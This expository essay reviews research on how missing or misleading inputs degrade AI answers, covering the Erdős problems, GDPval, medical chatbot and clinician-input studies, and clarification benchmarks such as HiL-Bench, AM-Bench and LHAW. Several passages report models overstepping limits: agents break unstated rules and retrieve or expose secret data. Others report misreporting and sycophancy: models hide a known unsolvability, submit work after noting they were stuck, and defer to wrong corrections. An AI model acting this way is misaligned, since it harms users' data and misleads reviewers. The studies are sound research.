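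Routinely checking the input against its source would not have caught the error in problem 75, because the website matched the paper it cited word for word. To catch it, someone had to know that Erdős had written the problem down more than once, or know the subject well enough to find the printed version odd. The same check would also miss that the canteen contract lacked its amendment.

The team planned to propose revised statements for the 50 problems. Rerunning Aletheia on them would show how many of the problems it can solve as intended. Until then, the 50 answers are evidence that the inputs were inadequate, but they provide little evidence about whether Aletheia would have solved the problems with better inputs. Some of the corrected problems are likely to be much harder than the ones Aletheia solved.

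### Why a proof checker cannot find a wrongly stated problem

Mathematicians can have software check a proof. In a system such as Lean, a person or a model writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and the program verifies that each step follows from the rules. This check is far stricter than a human reader's. It would presumably have exposed most of the 137 flawed answers, and would have ended the argument over problem 1051, because the solver would have had to write out the disputed step in full.

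But the program has only the formal statement and nothing to compare it with. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, proposes that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If someone copying it into Lean leaves out "greater than two", the statement becomes false, because two is not the sum of two primes. A model can then disprove it in a few lines. Lean will correctly certify this disproof, but the disproof has no bearing on the real conjecture, and nothing in the file reveals the mistake.

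Feng and colleagues therefore conclude that an expert still has to read a formally verified result in ordinary language and decide whether it addresses the intended question. They also note that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a model working in Lean has fewer known results to build on. A formal check also cannot show whether somebody published the same solution decades ago.

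Other exact checks also fail to catch missing or wrong inputs when they accept the question as given. A calendar program can confirm that sixty days from 1 March is 30 April, but that date is the wrong deadline if the notice period is ninety days.

A formal check still helps reviewers, because it nearly eliminates one cause of error and leaves more time for the others. In the Erdős project, a perfect proof checker could have removed up to 137 bad answers out of 200. The experts would then have had 63 statements to compare with what Erdős meant, and would still have had to reject 50.

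### Office tasks with shorter instructions

Bloom's database gives each problem in writing, but office work often begins with one sentence from a manager and a folder of files, and the worker has to find out the rest. Most tests of language models skip that stage. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what happens when a test includes it.

GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo. Professionals from the same occupation compare the model's product with a human expert's without being told which is which. In 47.6% of comparisons on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, graders judged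 the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be at least as good as the expert's.

Those results depend on careful requests. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and the request supplied the full context. In a separate experiment, the researchers shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length. They cut information about where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how the finished product should look. Human experts then graded the work of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on the shortened requests. GPT-5 did worse, which the researchers attribute to its difficulty working out the context itself.

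An invented example shows what such a cut might remove. The full request to an accountant is for a one-page summary of third-quarter results by branch, using the adjusted figures on the second sheet and leaving out the branch that closed in August. The short version is for a summary of third-quarter results by branch. A diligent accountant might find the adjusted figures in the files and notice the closure, but could not learn from the files that the finance director wants one page.

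The experiment combines two kinds of missing input. Some inputs were in the files, and a model could have found them by searching more thoroughly, so failing to find them is at least partly a model error. Others were preferences that nobody had written down. The result doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show how much a better model would help.

The experiment also gave the shortened requests only to GPT-5, not to people, and a newly hired accountant might have struggled with them too. Its scores aren't comparable with the published ones because it used an earlier version of the public tasks. It supports only the modest claim that one capable model produced worse professional work when the request contained less information, even with the reference files still available.

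GDPval probably understates the problem of missing inputs in ordinary offices. It excludes tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people, such as calls to colleagues to find out which figures are final. An outsider is most likely to lack something important on these tasks.

### What members of the public tell a chatbot

The people who shortened the GDPval requests knew what they were removing, but a patient describing symptoms usually doesn't know which details matter. For example, someone who tells a chatbot about chest pain might not mention an ache in their left arm because they think it came from carrying shopping. A doctor would ask about the arm. If the chatbot doesn't, it will base its advice on an incomplete account of the symptoms.

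Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this kind of conversation with 1,298 people in the UK. The participants worked through ten medical scenarios, trying to identify the underlying condition and choose a course of action. The researchers randomly assigned them to a comparison group or to a chatbot using GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Random assignment matters because people who choose to consult a chatbot may differ from those who don't.

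The researchers concluded that the chatbots gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers, and that people were better off with online searches or their own judgement. Yet language models now score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, where the questions include the relevant facts in an orderly form.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations. Participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, according to the journal's press summary (Nature Asia, 2026). The models also sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. Both causes of error were present in the document-search systems that Joren and colleagues examined, too.

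Thirty conversations are enough to show that people leave things out, but not how much of the poor performance this explains. Measuring that would require re-running the test with the omitted symptoms added. The chatbot may also have given good advice that the person didn't follow. In that case neither the inputs nor the model would be at fault, and a reviewer who read only the chatbot's replies would find nothing wrong.

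The three models are old by now, and a current one might ask more questions before giving advice. But the researchers also conclude that existing benchmarks and simulated conversations fail to predict the difficulties that arise with real users, and that warning should still apply to newer models.

### When an expert supplies the wrong input

Experts who write the request know which details matter, but they also have opinions about the answer, and these become part of the input. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a doctor's opinion on a model's diagnosis.

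They started with 78 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and dropped 17, mainly because nobody could have reached the right diagnosis from the opening description alone. In the terms used earlier, they kept the cases with sufficient context. For each of the remaining 61, a model had to produce a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a list of next steps, under three conditions:

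- The model received only the description of the case.
- It also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and sensible next steps.
- It also received a misleading list, from which the researchers had removed the right diagnosis, along with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly propose.

Whenever a doctor's view was included, the researchers instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic that view. They ran each case twenty times per condition on 21 versions of eight models. Some versions differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. The design is close to a large re-run test.

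The expert's view helped every version, and the right diagnosis appeared in the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often on average. This figure makes the models look better than they are, because the material they received already contained the right diagnosis, and copying the expert's list would have produced the same gain. Lopez and colleagues say they can't separate copying from better reasoning.

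The misleading view lowered the average score by 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. The size of the drop varied widely, so a hospital that tested only one model could have reached a very different conclusion depending on which it chose. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Llama 3.3 lost 17.2. GPT-5 with no reasoning step fell from 75.5% to 65.1%, but with more reasoning it lost only 1.7 to 4.4 points. Gemini 3 Pro's score barely changed.

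The recommended next steps are more worrying than the diagnoses. Doctors had used a World Health Organization scale, whose highest rating is death, to rate how much harm each bad recommendation could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal recommendations in at least one of its twenty runs, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%.

These percentages overstate the effect of the doctor's input, since a model may propose a bad test on its own. Comparing them with the unchanged runs corrects for this. Across all harmful steps, the misleading input raised GPT-4o's overlap with the doctor's list by 34.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Pro's by about half a point at most. Gemini would therefore have suggested nearly all the harmful steps it shared with the doctor even without the misleading input.

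When a doctor's poor suggestion in the prompt leads a model to a wrong answer, it seems sensible to record both a wrong input and a model error. The description of the case was still accurate and complete, and a competent doctor could have set aside a colleague's poor suggestion, so by that standard the model is at fault. But leaving the suggestion out would have prevented many of the errors, so the doctor shares the responsibility. It also seems sensible to fix whichever cause is easier to change, which will usually be the doctor's habit of giving an opinion before asking for one.

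The main danger for a reviewer is that the model presents the doctor's ideas as its own independent analysis. A doctor who sees a familiar diagnosis near the top of the list may take it as a second opinion that agrees with their own, when the model could just be repeating what they told it. If a model tends to conform, Lopez and colleagues suggest getting its view before adding the doctor's.

Adding a statement of uncertainty to the doctor's view, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", led the three models in this part of the study to recover the lost diagnoses while keeping the benefit of good advice. The statement worked less reliably against the most dangerous recommendations. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without such a statement, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one, depending on the wording.

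Running the same case many times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs worked better against potentially fatal suggestions. The average share of these suggestions repeated across the 21 versions fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, but the filter also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps. It failed for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which repeated around 30% of the potentially fatal suggestions in more than half of the runs.

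Another experiment bears on what happens when a reviewer corrects a model. The researchers asked each model to choose one diagnosis, then challenged its choice, arguing for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if it was right.

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis when wrong | Switched to the wrong diagnosis when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
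| Llama 3.3 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o agreed with nearly everyone, so the doctor could learn almost nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning was much harder to mislead, but it also rejected most of the valid corrections. When a model concedes to a reviewer, the reviewer learns something only if that model sometimes refuses to concede. This is another reason to correct an answer by supplying the missing document in a new conversation instead of telling the model that it is wrong.

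A medical student drafted the bad advice in the 61 cases and an experienced clinician reviewed it, so the experiment can't show how often real doctors supply something similar. A smaller part of the study used 92 sets of notes that 28 doctors had written about six other cases. In 25 of the 92 sets, the doctor had missed the right diagnosis and left out steps needed to reach it. GPT-4o, the only model tested on these notes, responded much as it did to the constructed advice. Six cases chosen for a research trial don't represent doctors' normal work, but the figure suggests that misleading expert input is common enough to plan for.

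### How many everyday errors come from inputs?

None of these studies answers this question. An experiment that removes or corrupts an input measures how much damage a bad input does, but it can't by itself show what share of errors bad inputs cause, because that also depends on how often inputs are bad.

The relationship is simple enough to write down. Let m be the share of questions that reach the model with a missing or wrong input. Let e₀ be the error rate when the inputs are sound, and e₁ the error rate on the same questions when they aren't. The share of all errors that better inputs would prevent is then:

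m(e₁ − e₀) / (e₀ + m(e₁ − e₀))

In an invented example, 10% of answers are wrong when the inputs are sound and 40% are wrong when the inputs are bad. Better inputs would prevent 13% of the errors if one question in twenty has a bad input, and 60% if half of them do. A bad input raises the chance of error by the same amount in both cases, so a laboratory could measure that effect perfectly and still not know which case describes a given office.

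Lopez and colleagues provide good estimates of the two error rates for difficult diagnoses, but they chose how often the input would mislead (m). The GDPval experiment also set m by deliberately shortening the requests. The Erdős project didn't deliberately introduce its faulty statements, and 50 of its 200 marked answers missed the intended problem. But those 200 came from a list of questions that had stayed open. A misprinted problem is more likely than a sound one to remain on such a list if experts are working on the correct version elsewhere, and more likely to have an easy proof that a model can find. Both effects raise the proportion. The conversations with members of the public come closest to everyday use, but participants were acting out scenarios, and the 30 transcripts don't support an estimate more exact than "often".

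To measure m in a real workplace, researchers would have to draw a random sample of questions, including those the model answered correctly, and ask someone who knows the facts what each input lacked. A sample of complaints and known errors wouldn't work, because it would leave out the bad inputs that caused no trouble. The work is slow because the person has to look for documents that nobody supplied.

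## Do models notice missing information and ask for it?

A model that lacks the amendment to the canteen contract can answer "sixty days", decline to answer, or ask whether anyone has changed the contract. Asking helps the reviewer most, because the manager then knows what to look for. This kind of question is a *clarification request*, which asks a person to supply missing information or clarify something ambiguous. When the model doesn't ask, a person has to find the gap without help, usually by reading an answer that looks finished.

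In most tests models have asked too rarely, although the best scores on one of them rose sharply during 2026.

### Declining to answer

Researchers first tested whether models decline to answer, a simpler skill than asking for what is missing. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 leading models questions from 20 datasets. Some of the questions had no known answer, and others lacked a necessary detail, rested on a false premise or depended on outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through intermediate steps, made models 24% worse at it on average. They got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on.

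Some models seem to detect that information is missing and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often don't say so in their answers. Gu and colleagues saw something similar in models' intermediate reasoning, so a reviewer who can read that reasoning may find a doubt that the answer omits.

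*AbsenceBench* (2025), subtitled "Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing", concerns text that someone has removed from a document. The difficulty of noticing a removal must depend on what it leaves behind. A jump from clause 14.2 to clause 14.4 is visible, but the canteen contract's missing amendment leaves no such gap.

The models in these 2025 tests are now old. When a model declines to answer, a reviewer also wants it to name the missing item, because otherwise somebody else has to find it.

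### Three hundred tasks with pieces missing

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask for missing information. The researchers work at Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models. They started with 300 tasks that leading models could already do. In half, the model queries a database to answer a question, and in the other half it changes the code of a real software project. Annotators then removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, creating 1,131 gaps.

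A necessary value is missing in 42% of the gaps. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about countries in the Middle East, a region people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question that asks about schools in northern California and then names schools in southern California.

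The annotators had to make each gap impossible to guess or look up, so they couldn't remove a value that an experienced programmer would assume by default, such as three retries after a failed connection. The team discarded a task if models passed it more than 5% of the time without asking, or if no model did well on it even when given all the missing information. When a model fails one of the remaining tasks, it is therefore mostly because it didn't obtain the information it needed.

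Many of the gaps become noticeable only after the work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about only 11% of the gaps in the database questions when it had no access to the databases, compared with 61% when it could explore them. A manager who asks the model at the start whether anything is missing will probably get a very incomplete list.

The model questions a simulated human, played by another language model, Llama 3.3, which has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets a listed gap, Llama 3.3 returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

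The team scores the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision, P, is the share of the model's questions that target a real gap. Recall, R, is the share of the gaps that the model's questions resolve. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a task has five gaps and the model asks fifty questions, four of which identify different gaps. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, which is 14.5%. An ordinary average would give 44%, which is generous for a model that asked fifty questions to find four gaps. If the model had found the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

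### What the models missed

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then with the option to ask for it.

| Model | Task type | Solved with full information | Solved with option to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions on target | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
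| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
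| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model did far worse when it had to work out what to ask. Much of the drop occurs because a task counts as solved only if the model resolves every gap in it. Database tasks have about four gaps each, and Claude resolved 61.2% of these gaps. If it had the same independent chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts and succeed at least once in three attempts on 36% of tasks. It actually solved 39.3% of tasks.

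By the same calculation, a model that resolves most gaps will still leave at least one unresolved in about six attempts out of seven. So a sensible question from the model is weak evidence that it has asked about everything. It may even be misleading, because a reviewer who has just answered two good questions is likely to feel that the model has the task under control.

Models did worse on the software tasks than on the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much general engineering practice that they fill a gap with a common pattern, even when the project needs something else. An undefined business term in a database question is easier to recognise as a gap.

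The team also used a model to classify more than 3,600 failures, and some of the examples show what a reviewer can look for. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. A reviewer could catch this mistake by checking each word of the request against the answer. In another task, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column called economic_resilience even though, according to its material, the column didn't exist in the live database. Claude more often recorded that it was stuck and then submitted something anyway.

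### Training a model to ask

The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B, a modest-sized open model, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that found a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of each task, it received a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found.

These numbers determine when it is worth interrupting someone with a question. In a task with four gaps, a question that hits a new gap adds 0.3 points plus a quarter of the bonus, or 0.55 in total. A question that misses loses 0.1 points. If q is the chance of a hit, asking raises the expected score when 0.55q is greater than 0.1(1 − q), or when q is above about 15%. A firm whose lawyers answer the questions might well want a higher threshold, since each question interrupts their work.

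Both precision and recall improved on tasks held back from training, and the model solved more of them. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about software, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it couldn't resolve. That may be right, but the evidence is limited. They held back only 30 tasks of each type, and both types use the same method of creating gaps and the same simulated human. Some of the improvement could come from learning which kinds of question that simulated human accepts.

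### Unclear goals and unstated rules

HiL-Bench counts a task as failed if any information gap remains. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the gaps by type and found that some visibly spoil the work and others don't.

They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared folder or writing a report from access logs. Each task has a full version and six versions with something vague or missing. The gap can be in the goal, the context (such as which files or sources to use) or the constraints (the rules on what the program may open or do). Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the software that assembles a model's input and runs its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

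With full instructions, the models completed 77.0% of runs and kept to the rules in 98.7%. The next table shows the other six versions.

| What the instructions lacked | Completed the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal was vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal was absent | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context was vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
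| Context was absent | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Rules were vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Rules were absent | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

On average across the vague and absent versions, unclear goals reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear rules reduced completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance by 73.0 points.

A reviewer will usually notice the first kind of failure, because the work is unfinished or plainly isn't what anyone wanted. The second kind is harder to notice, because the work is finished and may be correct in every detail. In the access-log task, DeepSeek's V4 Pro model wrote twelve reports across two of the harnesses, six with full instructions and six with vague rules. All twelve reports were identical, character for character. But when the rules were vague, the model broke them in all three runs in one harness, and in at least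 one of those runs it retrieved secret material that it didn't need. A reviewer could have discovered this only by reading the log of what the program opened.

In one harness, with the rules absent, GLM-5.3, another of the models, completed the task and also exposed secret or internal data in 119 of 141 runs. With full instructions, it did both in none of its runs.

These figures should be discounted somewhat. The researchers scored the models against rules that the instructions had omitted. A new employee who hadn't heard those rules might have broken them too, so it would be unfair to call every violation a model error. The researchers also deliberately placed restricted tools within reach, so the result doesn't show how often an office assistant would open a confidential file. But the models seldom asked about permission, even though that was where they most often made mistakes that left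 no sign in the finished work.

Of the gaps in these tests, the unstated rule is also the most similar to the missing contract amendment, because the request seems complete. HiL-Bench excludes such cases because its annotators could use only gaps that a reasonable engineer would think to consider.

Nobody answered the questions that models asked in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which the model asked a question, they substituted the results that the same model and harness achieved with full instructions. By this estimate, when the goal was missing, answers would raise the share of runs that both completed the task and followed the rules from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the rules were missing, the share would rise only from zero to 3.2%, because the model asked no question in 95% of those runs.

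How often models asked questions depended on the harness as well as the model. In the NullClaw harness, models asked a question in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three harnesses. An organisation that tests a model in one product and deploys it in another can't assume that the model will ask as often.

### When a question is worth the interruption

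A model could avoid silent guessing by asking about everything, but then the expert would be doing much of the work. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking questions helps in *LHAW*, another Scale AI project. They removed information from tasks in three existing tests and ran agents on the altered tasks to see which removals mattered. Of the 285 altered tasks they kept, 70 were benign, meaning that agents reliably worked out the missing detail, so asking about it would mostly waste someone's time.

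On 100 tool-use tasks, five models solved 87% to 100% of the original versions. They solved 39% to 47% of the incomplete versions in at least one of three attempts. When they could ask a simulated user, they solved 65% to 78%, which recovered much of the loss but not all of it.

The models differed widely in how often they asked for missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts at these tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On 100 software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11%, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Asking raised GPT-5.2's score on the software tasks by 22 points. Sonnet gained nothing from asking, but it had already solved 79% of them without help, more than any other model, so not asking can be reasonable when a model guesses well.

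Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The last column shows how much the option to ask raised the model's average score for partial progress on the tool-use tasks.

| What the model was told | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in progress score |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing extra | 186 | 23.3 points |
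| The user is working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| The user is sitting with you and waiting, so do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 124 questions were by far the most valuable. Going from the busy user to no extra instruction added 62 questions and 6.6 points. Going from there to the waiting user added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points. Those 80 questions probably aren't worth the time for a routine summary, but they might be for a notice that ends a contract. One sentence in the instructions more than doubled the number of questions, so it is worth telling a model how serious a mistake would be and how much time people have to answer.

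Vague wording can also make missing information harder to notice. Pu and colleagues observed that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident but wrong assumption, while deleting the detail sometimes prompted them to ask a question. In AM-Bench, models also asked about goals and context more often when the information was absent than when it was vague. A user who doesn't know which version of a document applies may do better to leave the version out than to write "the latest one".

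An answer can also arrive too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied the missing information at fixed points in the work, whether or not the model had asked. The researchers, from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, ran more than 6,000 trials on 84 incomplete tasks taken from LHAW. For the tool-use tasks, the share solved in at least one of three attempts was:

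| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

In this table, "input" means a data source or file, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere. A missing file affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by searching, while a misunderstood goal affects nearly every step. Most of the benefit of clarifying the goal was therefore gone by the time a third of the work was done.

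Gulati and colleagues also state that clarification after the midpoint of a task leaves an agent worse off than no clarification, but their figures don't support this as a general rule. On software tasks, supplying the goal 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. The groups are small (the goal column above covers 18 combinations of model and task), so the individual percentages could easily change with more data.

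In the tool-use results, an agent that received the goal late succeeded about half as often as one that had it from the start. This suggests that it is better for a reviewer to start the task again, as in the re-run test, than to correct a half-finished job.

When left to decide whether to ask, models asked late or not at all. In 300 further sessions on simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, around the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude completed 11% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, even though Claude asked less often. The models differ in too many ways to attribute Claude's higher completion rate to its questions.

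### Scores for the newest models

The HiL-Bench results became outdated quickly. In late May, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) still put the ceiling at around 30% for agents that had partial information and could ask for more. In June, Claude Opus 4.7 led Scale Labs' public ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 27.67%.

By October, Scale Labs ranked Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.89 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Scale Labs doesn't name the measure behind the October scores. It is presumably the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, which matches the June scores.

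If so, this is a large improvement in a few months, and it overturns the original finding that no leading model recovers more than a fraction of the performance it has with full information. Better programming alone isn't enough to pass these tasks, because almost no solution passes without the missing information.

There are reasons to be careful with the new scores. They are based on three attempts at each task, but a user normally gets one. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 79.67% over three attempts would correspond to a 41% chance of success on each. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them or on close imitations. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, also founded Scale AI, so a check by an unconnected group is desirable, although OpenAI's high score suggests that the progress isn't confined to one company.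 The October list also doesn't show how many questions the leading models asked, so we can't tell from it how much of people's time the improvement would take.

AM-Bench is equally recent, but its results are much less encouraging. Models asked questions in fewer than a third of runs under every condition, and they included GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier in 2026. The scores cited here for the two tests come from different models, and the tests also treat models differently. HiL-Bench tells the model that a knowledgeable person is available and instructs it to ask when it can't resolve something. That instruction may account for part of the difference, given how much a single sentence changed Claude's behaviour in LHAW. When a user types a request into an ordinary product, the model may not have received a similar instruction.

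### Planted gaps and simulated people

Researchers put the gaps into all of these tasks, which makes the results hard to apply to office work. Every HiL-Bench task is missing something, so its low scores don't mean that models get most everyday requests wrong. The rule against guessable gaps also makes failing to ask look more harmful than it usually is, because many real omissions have an obvious default that a model could correctly use without asking. But planting the gaps does give researchers a known list of everything the model should have asked about, which nobody has for real work.

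The simulated human is stricter than most colleagues. It rejects broad questions, and if a question covers two gaps, it addresses only one. A real database manager asked "how should I filter the pit stops?" would probably mention the time limit. In the team's own check, before further corrections, the simulated human also failed to recognise about 9% of valid questions. This strictness and these errors would make models look somewhat worse at asking than they are.

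In other respects, the simulated user is far too helpful. It replies at once, answers any number of questions and is always right. A real person may be in a meeting, or may have caused the information to be missing. If the model asks the catering manager whether anyone has amended the contract, and the manager has forgotten the amendment, the manager will say no. The model then has a wrong input as well as a missing one, and will answer "sixty days" with apparent confirmation. It would do better to ask the manager to check the firm's records for a signed amendment, since that doesn't depend on the manager's memory.

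## What can an expert know that the model does not?

A lawyer who reviews the answer about the canteen contract can improve on it in three ways. She may remember an amendment that nobody put in the folder. She may know the firm's unwritten rule that the director always phones a client before a formal notice goes out. Or she may read clause 14.3 more carefully than the model did.

So an expert can hold facts that nobody recorded, know unstated standards of what counts as good work, or have more skill in the subject. Some of these advantages last longer than others:

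| The expert's advantage | If someone gives the information to the model | If models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded facts | It disappears for that question | It remains, although a better model may ask for the fact |
| Unstated standards | It shrinks as far as people can put the standard into words or examples | It may shrink, if models infer standards from earlier work |
| Skill in the subject | It mostly remains | It may shrink or vanish |

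The lawyer can type the amendment's terms into the request in ten seconds, but she can't type in twenty years of reading contracts.

Experts can't always tell which advantage they are using. A lawyer who feels that "sixty days" is wrong may half remember the amendment, or she may just be used to longer notice periods. The re-run test helps here. If the model answers correctly once it has the missing fact or standard, it had enough skill but lacked information.

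### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's habits to predict that he is very likely to go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows the professor broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Its designers left out broken legs because they are rare, and nobody could list every rare event that might keep him at home.

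Meehl didn't think experts usually beat formulas. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which cites a review of 136 studies comparing experts' informal predictions with statistical ones. The experts did better in at most 5% of the studies.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl himself answered the broken-leg argument in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They accepted that a person who spots a real exception can beat the formula. But experts who are free to override a formula tend to see too many exceptions, so their changes introduce more errors than they correct.

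An expert's unfounded corrections can outweigh her well-founded ones, as an invented example shows. A formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right. An expert corrects three of the 20 errors because she knows facts the formula lacks, which brings the total to 83. She then reverses twelve more predictions on hunches unrelated to the outcome. Because most of the remaining predictions were right, she can expect to spoil about ten and rescue about two. The total falls to about 75, which is lower than the formula's 80 even though her first three corrections were right.

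When an expert overrules a formula's yes-or-no predictions, accuracy improves only if more than half of the predictions she overrules were wrong. The more accurate the formula is, the harder it is to find a set of predictions that are mostly wrong. On open questions, both the model's answer and the expert's replacement can be wrong, so she has to be right more often than the model on the answers she changes.

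Meehl's formula has no input for a broken leg, but anyone can tell a language model about one. The expert can therefore often supply the exception and ask again instead of overruling the answer. She still has to judge which exceptions are worth mentioning, and Lopez and colleagues showed in experiments that a doctor's mistaken view can make a model's diagnosis worse.

### Testing whether experts add information

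An obvious way to find out whether experts add anything is to compare their accuracy with the model's. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain why this can mislead. Suppose that an outcome Y depends on a recorded quantity X, an unrecorded one U, and chance:

Y = X + U + noise

An algorithm that receives only X can use it precisely. An expert who observes both X and U may register only whether each is high or low, and may also be inconsistent from day to day. She can easily be less accurate than the algorithm overall, even though her judgement contains information about U that no algorithm can get from X.

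Alur and colleagues therefore test something else. Let Ŷ be the expert's prediction. The hypothesis to be tested is

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that once the model's inputs are known, the expert's prediction carries no further information about the outcome. If H₀ is true, the expert adds nothing that a good enough algorithm couldn't extract from the same inputs. If the data contradict it, she must be drawing on something outside them.

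The procedure looks for pairs of cases that are identical in the model's inputs. Take an invented catering company that wants to predict which clients will renew their contracts. Its software records the size of each contract, its age and the number of complaints. An account manager also makes a forecast for each client, and the company finds twelve pairs of clients whose records match exactly:

| Number of pairs | What happened | Effect of swapping the manager's two forecasts |
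|---|---|---|
| 6 | One client renewed and one left, and the manager forecast both correctly | Two right forecasts become two wrong ones |
| 3 | One client renewed and one left, but the manager made the same forecast for both | None |
| 3 | Both clients renewed | None |

If the manager knew only the three recorded facts, she could not tell the clients in a pair apart, and her forecasts would be as likely to put them in the wrong order as the right one. The chance of ordering all six informative pairs correctly would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, so she probably has information that the software lacks. If she had got one of the six wrong, the chance of doing at least that well by luck would be 7 in 64, or about 11%, and the evidence would be weak.

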